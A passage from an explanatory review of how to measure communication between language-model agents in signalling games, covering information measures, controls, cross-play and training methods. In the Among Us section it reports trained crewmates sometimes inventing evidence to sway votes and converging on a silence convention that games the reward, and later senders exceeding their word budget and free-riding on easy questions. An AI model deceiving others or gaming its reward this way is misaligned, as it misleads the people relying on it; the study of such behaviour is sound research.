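$$0.45\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.55}+0.05\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.45}+0.10\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.55}+0.40\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.45}\approx 0.40\text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 1 bit. The receiver's policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is 0.40 whichever receiver listens, although success ranged from 22% to 85% depending on the receiver.

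Mutual information therefore detects a sender that babbles, even if the receiver is poor. It doesn't measure whether the words have their ordinary meanings, since a sender that swaps the two messages also scores 0.40 bits, or whether the information is useful. If 90% of senders are stalling, the same policy conveys 0.16 bits, yet the receiver's best guess is "stalling" after either message.

The formula is hard to apply to free text. If a researcher collects 100 negotiating emails and no two are identical, each email occurs with exactly one intent in that sample. Each therefore counts as a perfect clue under the formula, even if the sender wrote them all at random. The researcher has to group the emails by some shared feature first, or have a receiver read them.

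### Does the receiver respond?

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) named the two halves of the question, and researchers still use its terms. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means a message changes what the other agent does. Most measures in use at the time tested only for positive signalling.

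In their experiment, two small neural networks learned by trial and error to play games in which each could send a symbol before both acted. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, but this did not show that the agents were telling each other their plans. When the researchers repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before the other agent saw it, the link between the original message and the action was just as strong, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 in games with two actions each. The link arose because the same layers of the network produced both the message and the action. When separate networks produced them, it fell to 0.028.

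The agents had little reason to use the messages. A separate program could predict an agent's action from the payoffs alone almost as well as from the payoffs and the message together.

The same formula can measure the negotiators' listening if we replace the intent with the receiver's interpretation. This table applies that version to the original sender and the four receivers.

| Receiver | Intent and message (bits) | Message and interpretation (bits) | Intent and interpretation (bits) | Success |
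|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads naturally with probability 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 78% |
| Guesses | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reads naturally with probability 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Always reads naturally | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 85% |

The guessing receiver fails the listening test, as it should. But the receiver that reverses the readings gets the same score on all three information measures as the one that usually gets them right. So a sender can signal and a receiver can listen even when they misunderstand each other most of the time. Only the success rate detects this, because it compares the inferred intent with the true one.

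A listening test can also fail to detect that a receiver responds to messages. For example, a receiver may interpret "We need more time" as a stall after three extensions but as an honest request after a first draft. If a researcher pools both situations, the two responses can cancel out, and the message will seem to have no effect. Lowe and colleagues recommend holding the situation fixed, changing only the message, and measuring how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. In their experiment, changing the message made almost no difference in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the largest.

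### The shuffled-message test

Listing every possible message is harder with language models, but a researcher can still compare real messages with mismatched ones. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of models that sent each other ten numbers and then each chose whether to cooperate. They reduced each message to its most frequent number, kept the five most common of these as separate categories, and pooled the rest. They then calculated the mutual information between the message's category and the receiver's action.

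A positive result means little without a comparison, because small samples produce coincidences. With 50 runs and two receivers in each, there are 100 pairs of message and action. Even if the two were unrelated, six categories and two actions would show about 0.04 bits on average. So the researchers reassigned the messages among runs at random 300 times and recalculated the figure each time. They counted a result as significant if fewer than about 5% of the shuffled values reached the real one. (In games with several rounds, they moved each run's whole series of messages together, since neighbouring rounds resemble each other.)

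The researchers ran the test separately for each combination of model, game and assigned personalities. In single-round games, the receiver's action depended significantly on the message in 21 of 60 combinations when the prompt told agents to send a message made of numbers, and in 0 of 53 when a random number generator supplied the numbers. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each set. Random numbers rarely repeat, so most would fall into the pooled category, and the test might have missed a response to them. They therefore repeated the test with a feature that divides each kind of message into four equal groups, and the difference remained.

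In another condition, the prompt asked for random numbers and did not mention communication. Receivers still responded significantly to the numbers in 23 of 57 combinations. Positive listening therefore doesn't show that the sender was trying to convey anything. Buscemi and colleagues claim only that receivers are sensitive to features of the numbers, not that the agents share a code.

The researchers argue that in a single-round game, no common cause could explain the link between the received message and the receiver's action, because nothing else varies between runs. But the agents speak in turn, and both see both messages before acting. The first speaker's message may reflect what it is about to do, and the second speaker's reply may echo that message. In one run, the first agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence and the second continued it. A reply like this could match the first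 speaker's action even if the first speaker ignored it. The comparison with random numbers from outside the game doesn't rule this out, because those numbers can't echo the first speaker's message. Analysing only the second speaker's actions would remove the problem. So would giving the first speaker a reply from a different run and letting it choose again, rather than only shuffling the recorded data.

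### The choice of decoder

When messages are sentences, researchers usually estimate mutual information with a decoder, a program that predicts the hidden information from each message. The decoder acts as a receiver, so the estimate depends partly on the decoder, even though the measure was meant to describe only the sender.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored language models acting as advisers with a known bias. The hidden fact was a number between 0 and 1. They divided the facts and the decoder's guesses into 20 equal bins each, calculated the mutual information between the two, and divided it by the uncertainty about the fact. This normalised score is 1 if the messages reveal the fact's bin and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

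Over 98% of the messages contained a number. A decoder that read the number, and had learned from other messages how stated numbers related to the facts, scored 0.86 on average. One that took the stated number at face value scored 0.70. Two others that used only sentence embeddings scored 0.30 and 0.24 on the same messages. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts having similar lists. They capture topic and tone well but lose the difference between one string of digits and another.

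The most informative equilibrium would score 0.32. A researcher using only the embedding decoders would have concluded that the models were about as vague as the theory allows, or close to babbling, whereas the number-reading decoders lead to the conclusion that the models revealed more than that equilibrium predicts.

A case with a known answer settles the dispute. When the adviser has no bias, it has no reason to hide anything, so a working decoder should recover the fact. The researchers decided in advance that a decoder had failed if it accounted for less than 80% of the variation in the facts in this case. The decoder that scored 0.86 accounted for 99%, and the embedding decoder that scored 0.30 accounted for 53%.

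Apart from sampling error, a decoder's score is a minimum for how much information the message carries about the intent, because decoding cannot add information that the message lacked. A high score therefore shows that the information was there, but a low score may only mean that the decoder failed to extract it.

However, sampling error can be large. With 200 messages in each group and a grid of 20 by 20 bins, guesses unrelated to the facts but spread evenly over the bins would score about 0.3 by chance. An embedding decoder's guesses are probably less evenly spread, which would reduce the effect, but part of its 0.30 may still be noise. Shuffling the messages and rescoring them would show how much.

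Language models also differ as readers of ordinary prose. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using a list of forbidden ones. Two models then read the descriptions. For one set, the start of the target word was among the reader's ten most likely guesses 17.0% of the time with Google's Gemma 3 and 8.8% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For another set by the same writer, the figures were 11.3% and 3.6%. These percentages depend on the reader, so they don't measure clarity alone, but both readers scored higher on the first set. Comparing the clarity of two sets of messages is therefore safer than stating how clear either one is, particularly when several receivers agree on the comparison.

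### Swapping partners

Scoring every sender with every receiver is more thorough. Suppose two language models, A and B, each play both roles in the negotiation game. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender A** | 96% | 62% |
| **Sender B** | 64% | 94% |

The models succeed about 95% of the time when each is paired with a copy of itself, but only 63% of the time on average when they are paired with each other. A researcher who tested only the copies would miss this drop. Neither model is a poor sender or receiver in general, since each does well in both roles with its own copy. The most likely explanation is that each model shares habits of phrasing and interpretation with its copy.

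If the top row were 96% and 70% and the bottom row 90% and 64%, the table would instead show that B was simply weaker than A, mainly at interpreting. Receiver B would score 26 points lower than receiver A with either sender, and sender B would score six points lower than sender A with either receiver. B's 64% with its own copy would not be enough to show which role caused the low score.

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built such a table for a word game. A sender and a receiver share four secret keywords. The sender gives hints, and both the receiver and an eavesdropper try to match them to the keywords. Two of the players were simple programs that chose hints by word similarity, each with its own similarity rankings. Each program worked well with a copy of itself, even when its hints were obscure. When paired with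 each other, the two programs miscommunicated in most games once they could choose from more than 128 hints per keyword. For the keyword "fire", for example, one program might choose "oil", which it ranked as the 50th most similar word but which was not in the other program's top thousand.

The language models showed no such advantage when paired with copies of themselves. How often a pair miscommunicated depended mainly on which model was the receiver. This suggests that shared habits are a small problem when models use ordinary words, though the result covers only a few models.

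Shared habits seem to matter more when messages depart from ordinary language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe one of ten images in an invented language that outsiders would find hard to follow. When the receiver did not have the sender's vocabulary, two copies of GPT-4o still identified up to 71% of flags. They beat the best pairs of different models by about 30 percentage points on average.

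For this reason, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) used a sender and receiver from different companies in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*. The models had to build a code from meaningless symbols, and the researchers also tested the code on objects that had not appeared during play. In the easier of the two games, the pair still beat a baseline without a code when neither model could see earlier rounds. This rules out a memorised list of past successes as the explanation, which swapping partners alone would not do.

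Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so success between them still doesn't show that people would understand. Lupu and colleagues therefore replayed ten games between people, keeping the human senders' hints but replacing the human receivers with models. The human receivers had made 11 errors in total. Claude 3.7 averaged 12.7, GPT-4o 17.3, and the smallest Llama model 20, which was the maximum because each game ended at the second error. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A replay also puts the new receiver at a disadvantage, because the sender chose each hint for somebody else and cannot adjust when the new receiver makes a mistake.

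Some people are better listeners than others, which can skew a comparison between model senders. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), each listener played one game with a model trained to communicate efficiently and one with a comparison model, in random order. Because both models had the same listeners, a difference between their results can't be due to one having better listeners.

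### Controls

Results from a full table of partners can still be misleading if the receivers could have found the intent some other way, or if the players didn't understand the game. Each of these controls addresses one such problem.

| Control | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest intent | Success that comes from the prior | Clues in the conversation |
| Show the conversation without the message | Intents guessable from context | Receivers that fail only because the gap confuses them |
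| Substitute a message from another run | Receivers that ignore the wording | Whether a receiver's response is correct |
| Search messages for the label or answer | Intents given away outright | Close paraphrases of the label |
| Send unmistakable messages | Receivers that cannot do the task at all | Failures on subtler messages |
| Ask players about the rules and payoffs | Players that misunderstand the game | Players that understand the rules but don't apply them |

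The chance level is the prior probability of the most common intent, not one divided by the number of intents. A researcher should also report how often the receiver infers each intent when it is the true one, because high overall accuracy can hide partial pooling.

A game that allows repeated attempts especially needs a condition without messages. Agents can succeed by trial and error, so success alone is weak evidence that they understood each other's messages. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, gave two agents different clues about where to place objects on a table. Llama 3.1 succeeded 85% of the time when fine-tuned to play without communicating, but 27% of the time when fine-tuned to share and request clues. The silent agents did well by trying one placement after another. When people played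 with the best agents, they succeeded about as often with a silent partner (91%) as with a fully communicative one (92%), but the silent partner made nearly twice as many rejected placements and left people more confused.

A message can correlate perfectly with the intent and still give the receiver no new information, because the context may already reveal the intent. Suppose a negotiator always wants to stall after a missed deadline and asks for more time, and always wants to settle after receiving a finished contract and offers to sign. If the two situations are equally common, the message carries 1 bit about the intent overall. But a receiver who has followed the exchange knows the intent before the message arrives. The test should therefore measure the mutual information between message and intent within each situation, which here is 0. This is a risk in LinguaGame, where the receiver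 sees the conversation so far.

Replacing a message with an email on the same subject, sent by a negotiator with a different intent, is a safer way to measure the message's contribution than deleting it. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar kind of input even if the missing part contained nothing useful. The replacement keeps the input familiar. If the receiver's answer stays the same, the wording made no difference to it.

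Leaks can occur on either side. LinguaGame's receiver learns the true intent before it infers the strategy, which is a leak in the design. Senders can also give the answer away. The Taboo prompt told models to avoid the forbidden words but didn't explicitly forbid the target word itself. When the program also blocked the forbidden words during generation, about 18% of the descriptions by gpt-oss-20b without reasoning broke the rules, nearly always because they contained the target. Candussio and colleagues counted these cases separately. A score based only on correct guesses would have counted them as excellent communication. In a game about intents, the equivalent is a sender that copies a label from its prompt when the receiver has the same list. (A lawyer who says "I challenge the legality of these receipts" comes close to doing this, but lawyers do talk that way, so deleting every such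 message would make the test unrealistic. Reporting the results with and without them is better.)

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested each adviser's comprehension by asking which action the receiver would want and which the adviser itself would want. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 times and Llama 3.3 only once. Llama's messages revealed a lot about the facts, but since it usually couldn't identify both preferences, it may just have been repeating the number in its prompt. Its score still measures what a receiver could learn from its messages, but is much weaker evidence that it chose to be candid.

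## Does adjusting both policies help?

To test LinguaGame, Ye and colleagues compared three systems on 50 civil cases and 50 debates, all running on Qwen2.5-32B. In the plain system, the agents took turns speaking without choosing an intent. In the second system, each agent chose an intent and a strategy and then wrote one utterance to fit them. The full system added the game, which picks each utterance from three candidates.

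Eight graduate students rated every dialogue from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced it. Four were linguistics students, who judged clarity and conciseness. The other four were law students, who judged the arguments (how well grounded and logical they were) and the tactics (how well the speakers responded to earlier moves).

| Rating | Plain | With intents | With intents and the game |
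|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Conciseness | 3.59 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Argument | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Tactics | 3.34 | 3.39 | 4.01 |

Choosing an intent first made little difference, and only the gain in conciseness was statistically significant. Adding the game raised all four ratings in both court and debates. It raised argument quality by 0.59, about ten times as much as choosing an intent did.

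### What the ratings measure

Ye and colleagues designed the game to help agents convey what they mean, but they did not ask the annotators to identify anyone's intent. An utterance can therefore be rated well and still fail to convey the intent behind it. For example, "The defendant raises no objection" is a clear, short and natural reply to a judge, and a reader who didn't know that the lawyer meant to challenge the evidence would find nothing wrong with it. A direct test would be to show annotators the list of intents and strategies and ask which one each utterance carried out.

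Conciseness is the rating closest to a measure of efficient communication, but the game did not make the dialogues shorter. The average trial ran to about 14,400 tokens in the plain system, 8,100 with intents and 8,800 with the game. Adding intents cut the text by over 40% but raised the conciseness rating only slightly, while adding the game lengthened the text and raised the rating almost four times as much. This is possible because the annotators were judging repetition and digression, not length, but it suggests that the rating also reflects how good a dialogue seems overall.

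The annotators must also have skimmed the dialogues. Each spent about 56 hours on the work, and the reported averages imply some 2.3 million tokens across the three systems. Even if they had spent all that time reading dialogues, they would have had to read nearly 700 tokens a minute, or around 500 English words, which is twice an ordinary reading speed. They also had 3,290 single turns to judge. Skimming doesn't obviously favour one system, and the annotators agreed with each other fairly well, but it makes the fine distinctions between argument and tactics harder to trust.

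### The turns that the game changed

A second evaluation covered single turns. The sender's initial policy favours one of the three candidates, and the game changed this choice in 1,366 of 8,139 turns (16.8%). Ye and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these turns, showed annotators the preceding utterance and the three candidates, and asked which candidate followed best. The annotators preferred the game's choice in 78.1% of the sampled turns and the initial policy's choice in 9.5%.

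For comparison, the researchers gave three language models the whole dialogue and the same candidates, and asked each to choose the most appropriate next utterance. The last column excludes turns where annotators preferred the original. It shows the share of the other turns in which they preferred the new choice to the remaining candidate.

| Selection method | Turns changed | New choice preferred | Original preferred | Remaining candidate preferred | New choice over remaining candidate |
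|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaGame | 1,366 | 78.1% | 9.5% | 12.4% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 972 | 51.2% | 34.2% | 14.6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 318 | 44.0% | 17.6% | 38.4% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,503 | 36.7% | 22.5% | 40.8% | 47% |

The last column matters because the original may be easy to beat. The initial policy favours short candidates regardless of quality, so any method that departs from it could look good. But avoiding the initial policy's choice would not help a method choose between the other two candidates. Qwen and Llama did no better than chance at this, while LinguaGame picked the candidate that annotators preferred six times out of seven.

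The percentages cover different turns, because each method is scored only on the turns it changed. A method that stepped in only when the best candidate was obvious would therefore score well. One way to allow for this is to subtract the changes for the worse from the changes for the better and divide by all 8,139 turns. If the samples are representative, LinguaGame still leads by a wide margin on this measure, with a net improvement in 11.5% of turns, compared with 2.6% for Llama, 2.0% for DeepSeek and 1.0% for Qwen.

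This is the best evidence for the method, although the comparison was somewhat uneven. The re-ranking models saw the whole dialogue when choosing, but the annotators judged only whether a candidate followed the preceding utterance. A model would therefore have lost if it rejected a reply that followed smoothly but repeated a point from ten turns earlier. The re-ranking models were also told only to pick the most appropriate utterance, whereas LinguaGame had the speaker's intent and an interpretation of each candidate. Its advantage could come entirely from that extra information rather than from adjusting the policies.

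### The comparison that is missing

The full system differs from the one with intents in several ways. The agent writes three candidates instead of one, the model's initial probabilities rank them, the receiver reads each one, and then the two policies adjust to each other. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to better selection of utterances, reasoning that both systems choose intents and strategies by the same procedure. That is reasonable, but the same procedure can lead to different choices. Once the game changes one utterance, the rest of the conversation differs, and every later intent may differ too.

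The researchers could not tell whether adjusting both policies helps, because they did not run a version in which the receiver reads the candidates and the sender responds to that reading, but the receiver never updates. They also did not rate dialogues from a version that took the most probable of the three candidates.

Adjusting only the sender's policy may well work as well as adjusting both. In the medical receipts example, a sender facing a fixed receiver already contests the receipts' validity with probability 0.95, so updating the receiver too would add almost nothing. Updating the receiver makes a difference when a sentence that seems clear is also what a sender with another intent would say.

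Suppose a lawyer wants to question the other side about some missing originals and is choosing between "We would like to know where the originals are" and "So the claimant doesn't have the originals?" The receiver initially takes the first sentence as Questioning with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.60, and otherwise takes either as Asserting. A questioning lawyer is equally likely to use either sentence at first, but an asserting lawyer would use the second with probability 0.9. The two intents are equally likely, neither has strategies, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

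With a fixed receiver, the sender picks "So the claimant doesn't have the originals?" with probability 0.62, because the receiver is slightly more likely to take it as a question. If both policies update by LinguaGame's formulas, the receiver comes to treat that sentence as a sign that the lawyer is making an assertion. The sender then picks "We would like to know where the originals are" instead, with probability above 0.99.

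Whether this is an improvement depends on the listener. LinguaGame discards the updated receiver policy after each turn, so that policy can affect the dialogue only through the sentence the program chose. The opposing lawyer who replies is the ordinary model. If it interprets sentences as the initial receiver does, it will take the chosen sentence as a question with probability 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the rejected one. Adjusting both policies would then slightly reduce the chance that the actual listener understands. A human reader who considers what else the lawyer could have said might still find the chosen sentence clearer.

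The abstract of Ye and colleagues' July 2026 version mentions no new comparison. Running one on the existing candidates would take little work, because the fixed-receiver version needs only probabilities that the system already calculates, and annotators would have to judge only the turns where the two versions disagree. There may be few such turns, since under the printed formulas the receiver's policy hardly changes when the model gave the true intent a low probability.

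### Updating in the Consensus Game

The Consensus Game, which Jacob and colleagues tested in 2023, comes closer to providing the comparison. Its updated sender and receiver each rank candidate answers to a question with a known solution, so the results can be measured by accuracy instead of ratings. The experiments used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models are now very old, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

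On RACE-high, a set of reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, the larger model scored 47.9% when it ranked answers by how likely it was to give them. It scored 55.1% when it ranked them by how strongly it judged them correct. The updated receiver scored 62.8%.

The game accounts for only part of that gain. The sender's starting policy, rescaled before any updates, scored 58.9% by itself, so the updates added 3.9 points. In ten of twelve cases, covering six sets of questions at two model sizes, the better of the two updated policies beat every tested method without updates, by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

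One of the two exceptions was a large drop in the receiver's accuracy on HHH, a set of 200 questions about which answer is more helpful, honest or harmless. The larger model's receiver started at 69.2% and its sender at 57.9%, and both scored 61.1% after updating. This is probably because the computation pulls the two policies towards agreement without accounting for which is more reliable, so a poor sender can make a good receiver worse. Letting the sender move freely while holding the receiver close to its starting policy raised the score to 70.6%, about three more correct answers than the starting receiver gave, but this required knowing that the receiver was the more reliable of the two.

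Jacob and colleagues did not test a version in which only one player updates, either. Their results show that mutual adjustment can improve on both starting policies when the correct answer is known, but not that both policies have to change.

### Training both roles in Among Us

Unlike LinguaGame and the Consensus Game, training changes the language model itself, so a receiver's improvement carries over to the next message. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a text version of the video game Among Us.

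Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates have tasks to finish, and the imposter tries to kill them when nobody is watching. When a crewmate reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or complete the tasks. The imposter has a private goal, but the crewmates all want to know the same hidden fact, the imposter's identity. Each has seen only part of the evidence, so every crewmate is both a sender and a receiver. Unlike LinguaGame's receiver, no player has to infer the purpose of an utterance.

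Plain reinforcement learning, which makes choices more probable when they lead to reward, works badly here because the reward depends mostly on who wins. A helpful remark may come before a defeat, and a crewmate can vote for the wrong player and still win if the others vote correctly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added a separate training signal for each role. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for now. The listening loss for a crewmate is

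$$L=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau)$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. If the crewmate gives the imposter a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. If a message raises this to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. Training reduces the loss, so the model learns which observations and messages point to the imposter.

No such correct answer exists for what to say, so the sender's signal depends on the effect of its message. The speaking reward is

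$$r=B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}$$

where $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter. Suppose a witness is 90% sure who the killer is and two other crewmates are at 30%, so that $B=1.5$. If the witness's account moves the other two to 70%, $B$ rises to 2.3 and the witness earns 0.8. The imposter's training reverses the sign, so it learns to steer suspicion elsewhere.

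The untrained model won fewer than 20% of games as the crew. Plain reinforcement learning did considerably better, and the full method won about twice as often as that. Most of that last gain came with the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. When imposters trained against the crewmates over several rounds, the crew's win rate settled at 51% to 56%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that only the receiver needs training. One network plays both roles, so a model that has learned what identifies an imposter also has more useful things to say. Sarkar and colleagues noticed that the crewmates shared their suspicions even without the speaking reward. The researchers also added the signals in a fixed order and had no version with the speaking reward but not the listening loss. A reward for changing beliefs may well be worth little when the listeners already draw good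 conclusions from ordinary remarks. (They did find that training for listening alone makes a decent crewmate. Training that starts from this model and rewards only the game's outcome soon destroys the ability to identify imposters.)

The speaking reward is higher when a message moves others towards the right answer, even if the message is false, and this flaw matters outside a game. A crewmate who suspects the right player gets a higher reward for a convincing lie than for honestly saying "I'm not sure". The trained crewmates often accused a player directly and cited evidence, such as someone walking away from the room with the body, but they sometimes invented the evidence.

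*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) also separates the two abilities. It describes one reward for inferring hidden roles and another for changing other players' beliefs or decisions, because a player can work out the roles without persuading anyone, or swing a vote without knowing them.

### The silence convention

When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes found a much simpler way to win. Each crewmate produced only blank lines on its turn to speak, while the imposter, which was not learning at that stage, kept talking. Everyone then voted out the one player who had spoken. In a variant, the crewmates stayed in the starting room and ejected whoever left it. The crews that did this won nearly every game.

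In signalling-game terms, this is a highly informative code in which silence means "crewmate", speech means "imposter", and the receivers read both correctly. It would pass tests of whether messages vary with the hidden fact and whether receivers respond to them. The new training signals don't discourage it, because a crewmate who suspects the only speaker has a low listening loss, and staying silent clears a crewmate of suspicion. That raises the probability the others assign to the true imposter, which earns the silent crewmate a speaking reward.

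But the code works only against an imposter who doesn't know it, since one who learned to keep quiet would defeat it. Every crewmate also has to follow the code, because a newcomer who reported what they had seen would be eliminated next.

Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention by freezing one crewmate, so that its policy did not change while the others trained. The frozen crewmate was a copy that had trained only to listen, and it kept talking. When an innocent player and the imposter both speak, "eject whoever speaks" no longer identifies the imposter, and crewmates who chose between the two at random would be wrong half the time. The other crewmates then do better by using what the players say.

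The equilibrium computations used a reference policy because of the same worry, but a penalty for leaving ordinary language is not enough here. Sarkar and colleagues had to tune such a penalty carefully to stop the discussions from turning into random tokens. A partner who doesn't share the convention gives the crewmates a reason to avoid it, because they lose games when they use it.

Training both players together can work. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) describes jointly training a speaker to describe an image and a listener to pick it out. Training was stable, though accuracy improved only slightly. Anand and colleagues optimised the two models' prompts rather than their weights, and had more trouble in the harder of their games. The sender kept assigning one message to several objects, and the receiver saw too few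 successes to learn from. They got a code that extended to new objects when they combined a penalty for reused messages, a record of past successes in the receiver's prompt, and a schedule that optimised the sender before the receiver, which can't learn much while the sender's code is still changing.

### Training only the sender

Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026) froze the receiver in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*. Two to six senders each see one image of a scene, such as a room from one corner. Each also gets a question about the whole scene and writes a message, aiming for at most 60 words. The receiver sees no images and uses the messages and the question to pick an answer from a list.

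For each training question, the senders produce four sets of messages. The frozen receiver reads each set, and the reward is the probability the receiver gives to the right answer. Training makes the messages in the higher-reward sets more likely. In the simplest version, all the senders share the reward equally. Another version also credits each sender according to how much the reward drops without that sender's message.

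The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, in every role. This table gives its accuracy on the 677 test questions that the larger Qwen3-VL-32B could not reliably answer without an image.

| Senders' training | Accuracy | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Imitating their own successful messages | 31.0% | 57.2 |
| Shared reward | 34.7% | 48.6 |
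| Shared reward plus credit for each sender | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| As above, with easy questions added to training | 27.2% | 29.3 |
| No messages: one model sees every image | 38.7% | – |

The best-scoring senders closed 65% of the gap between the untrained team and a single model with all the images. Since the receiver's weights never changed, the improvement must have come from the senders. They learned to put information relevant to the question first and to mention landmarks that other senders could probably see too.

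The training had no penalty for length, and the highest-scoring senders also learned to exceed their 60-word budget, averaging 108 words. Extra words help even without training. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh raised the untrained senders' budget to 128 words, accuracy with a simpler receiver rose from 29.1% to 31.9%. The result for senders trained on the shared reward alone is more convincing, because they kept to the budget and scored only half a point less, a difference of about three questions.

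Adding easy questions, which the receiver could answer without any message, led the senders to free-ride. They earned reward on these questions whatever they wrote, so their messages shrank to 29 words. They then wrote equally uninformative messages when the receiver needed the information, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained team. As in the silence convention, the players could reach the rewarded outcome without telling each other what they had seen.

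Chaudhuri and Ghosh estimate that better messages could raise accuracy much further. They drew eight sets of messages from the untrained senders and kept, for each question, the set that gave the right answer the highest probability. Accuracy rose to 58.9%, compared with 38.7% for a model that sees everything. Some of this gain is luck, because a receiver that guessed at random each time among four options would pick the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time.

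### Does the improvement survive a new receiver?

Senders trained against one frozen receiver may learn its quirks instead of learning to be clear. Chaudhuri and Ghosh's results on this are mixed. They trained senders with a receiver that answers immediately, but the accuracies in the table come from one that reasons step by step before answering. Senders trained on the shared reward gained 6.0 points with the reasoning receiver but only 1.6 with the one used in training.

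The extra credit for each sender looked less robust with another model, InternVL3.5-8B. On the same test set, its senders scored 1.6 points above untrained ones with the familiar receiver and 0.7 below them with the reasoning receiver. On questions that a different model had sorted, the same senders did better with the reasoning receiver. Both receivers were the same model as the senders, run with different prompts, so these results don't show how a different model or a person would do as the receiver.

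Senders can be tested with partners they did not train with. *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021) describes an early design that trained speakers with some listener models and tested them with others, which had been trained on separate data. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* also tests the trained senders with people. In training, a sender describes one of four images to a frozen receiver, and each image comes up repeatedly. The sender makes four attempts at each description, and training favours the shortest one that the receiver understands over any that are longer or fail.

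When these senders described photographs to human listeners, their messages became 41% shorter during a game, and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. The listeners also responded faster than they did to senders that hadn't learned to be brief. Senders trained for success alone reached higher accuracy, but their messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. Senders trained for brevity alone wrote short messages that were hard to understand. So a sender that practises only with a frozen model can learn to communicate better with people, at least about pictures. Rewarding brevity could also plausibly shorten the 108-word messages.

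A reward that reflects more than success or failure may also help. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports better descriptions when the reward depends on where a model of the listener looks while searching for the object, so the sender learns from the search itself as well as its outcome.

However, no reward for the sender can correct flaws in the receiver. In one of Chaudhuri and Ghosh's examples, the receiver had to count the tennis courts in five aerial photographs of the same area, which had two. Because the light and angle differed, one sender reported a blue court, another a red one and a third two green ones. Each message was accurate and within the word limit. The receiver tried to avoid double counting and correctly recognised that three descriptions of a church referred to one building, but it still counted four courts with complete confidence. The senders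 could try to describe landmarks around each court, but they write at the same time and can't see each other's images. If the receiver had been trained with the senders instead of frozen, it might have learned that colour is a poor way to tell courts apart.

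## How language models behave as senders

The senders in the last section earned more when receivers understood them. Other researchers have given language models a reason to withhold information, either because the receiver would use it against them or because someone else is listening.

### Adding the bias to the fact

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested four language models as biased senders, like a roofer who wants somewhat more work than the roof needs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received a fact, its own bias and its goal, and had to send one short message. The study used 200 facts per model for each combination of five bias levels and three prompt versions, which produced 12,000 messages in total.

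The models scored 0.94 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.78 at a bias of 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the messages fully reveal the fact. The most informative equilibrium would score 0.53 and 0.18 at the same biases. The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but they remained much more specific than "minor damage" or "major damage".

Most messages were a number, roughly the fact plus the sender's bias. If the fact was 0.30 and the bias 0.12, a typical message would be "0.42". A receiver that believed this message would do what the sender wanted, but one that knew the sender's habit would subtract 0.12 to get 0.30.

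This pair of policies isn't an equilibrium because, as with the roofer and the owner, the sender gains by adding 0.12 more than whatever fixed amount the receiver subtracts.

Still, the models' policy is the best reply to a trusting receiver, and no policy does better against a receiver who has learned the sender's habits. That receiver's actions match the facts on average, so under any policy they fall short of what the sender wants by an average of the sender's bias, and vague messages only add error to that shortfall.

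The researchers later extended the experiment to eight models and 39,569 messages. The four new models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, all reason before answering. Every model still over-revealed. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct equilibrium interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four older models almost never did. But giving the models this hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, so being more precise without it had generally not hurt them.

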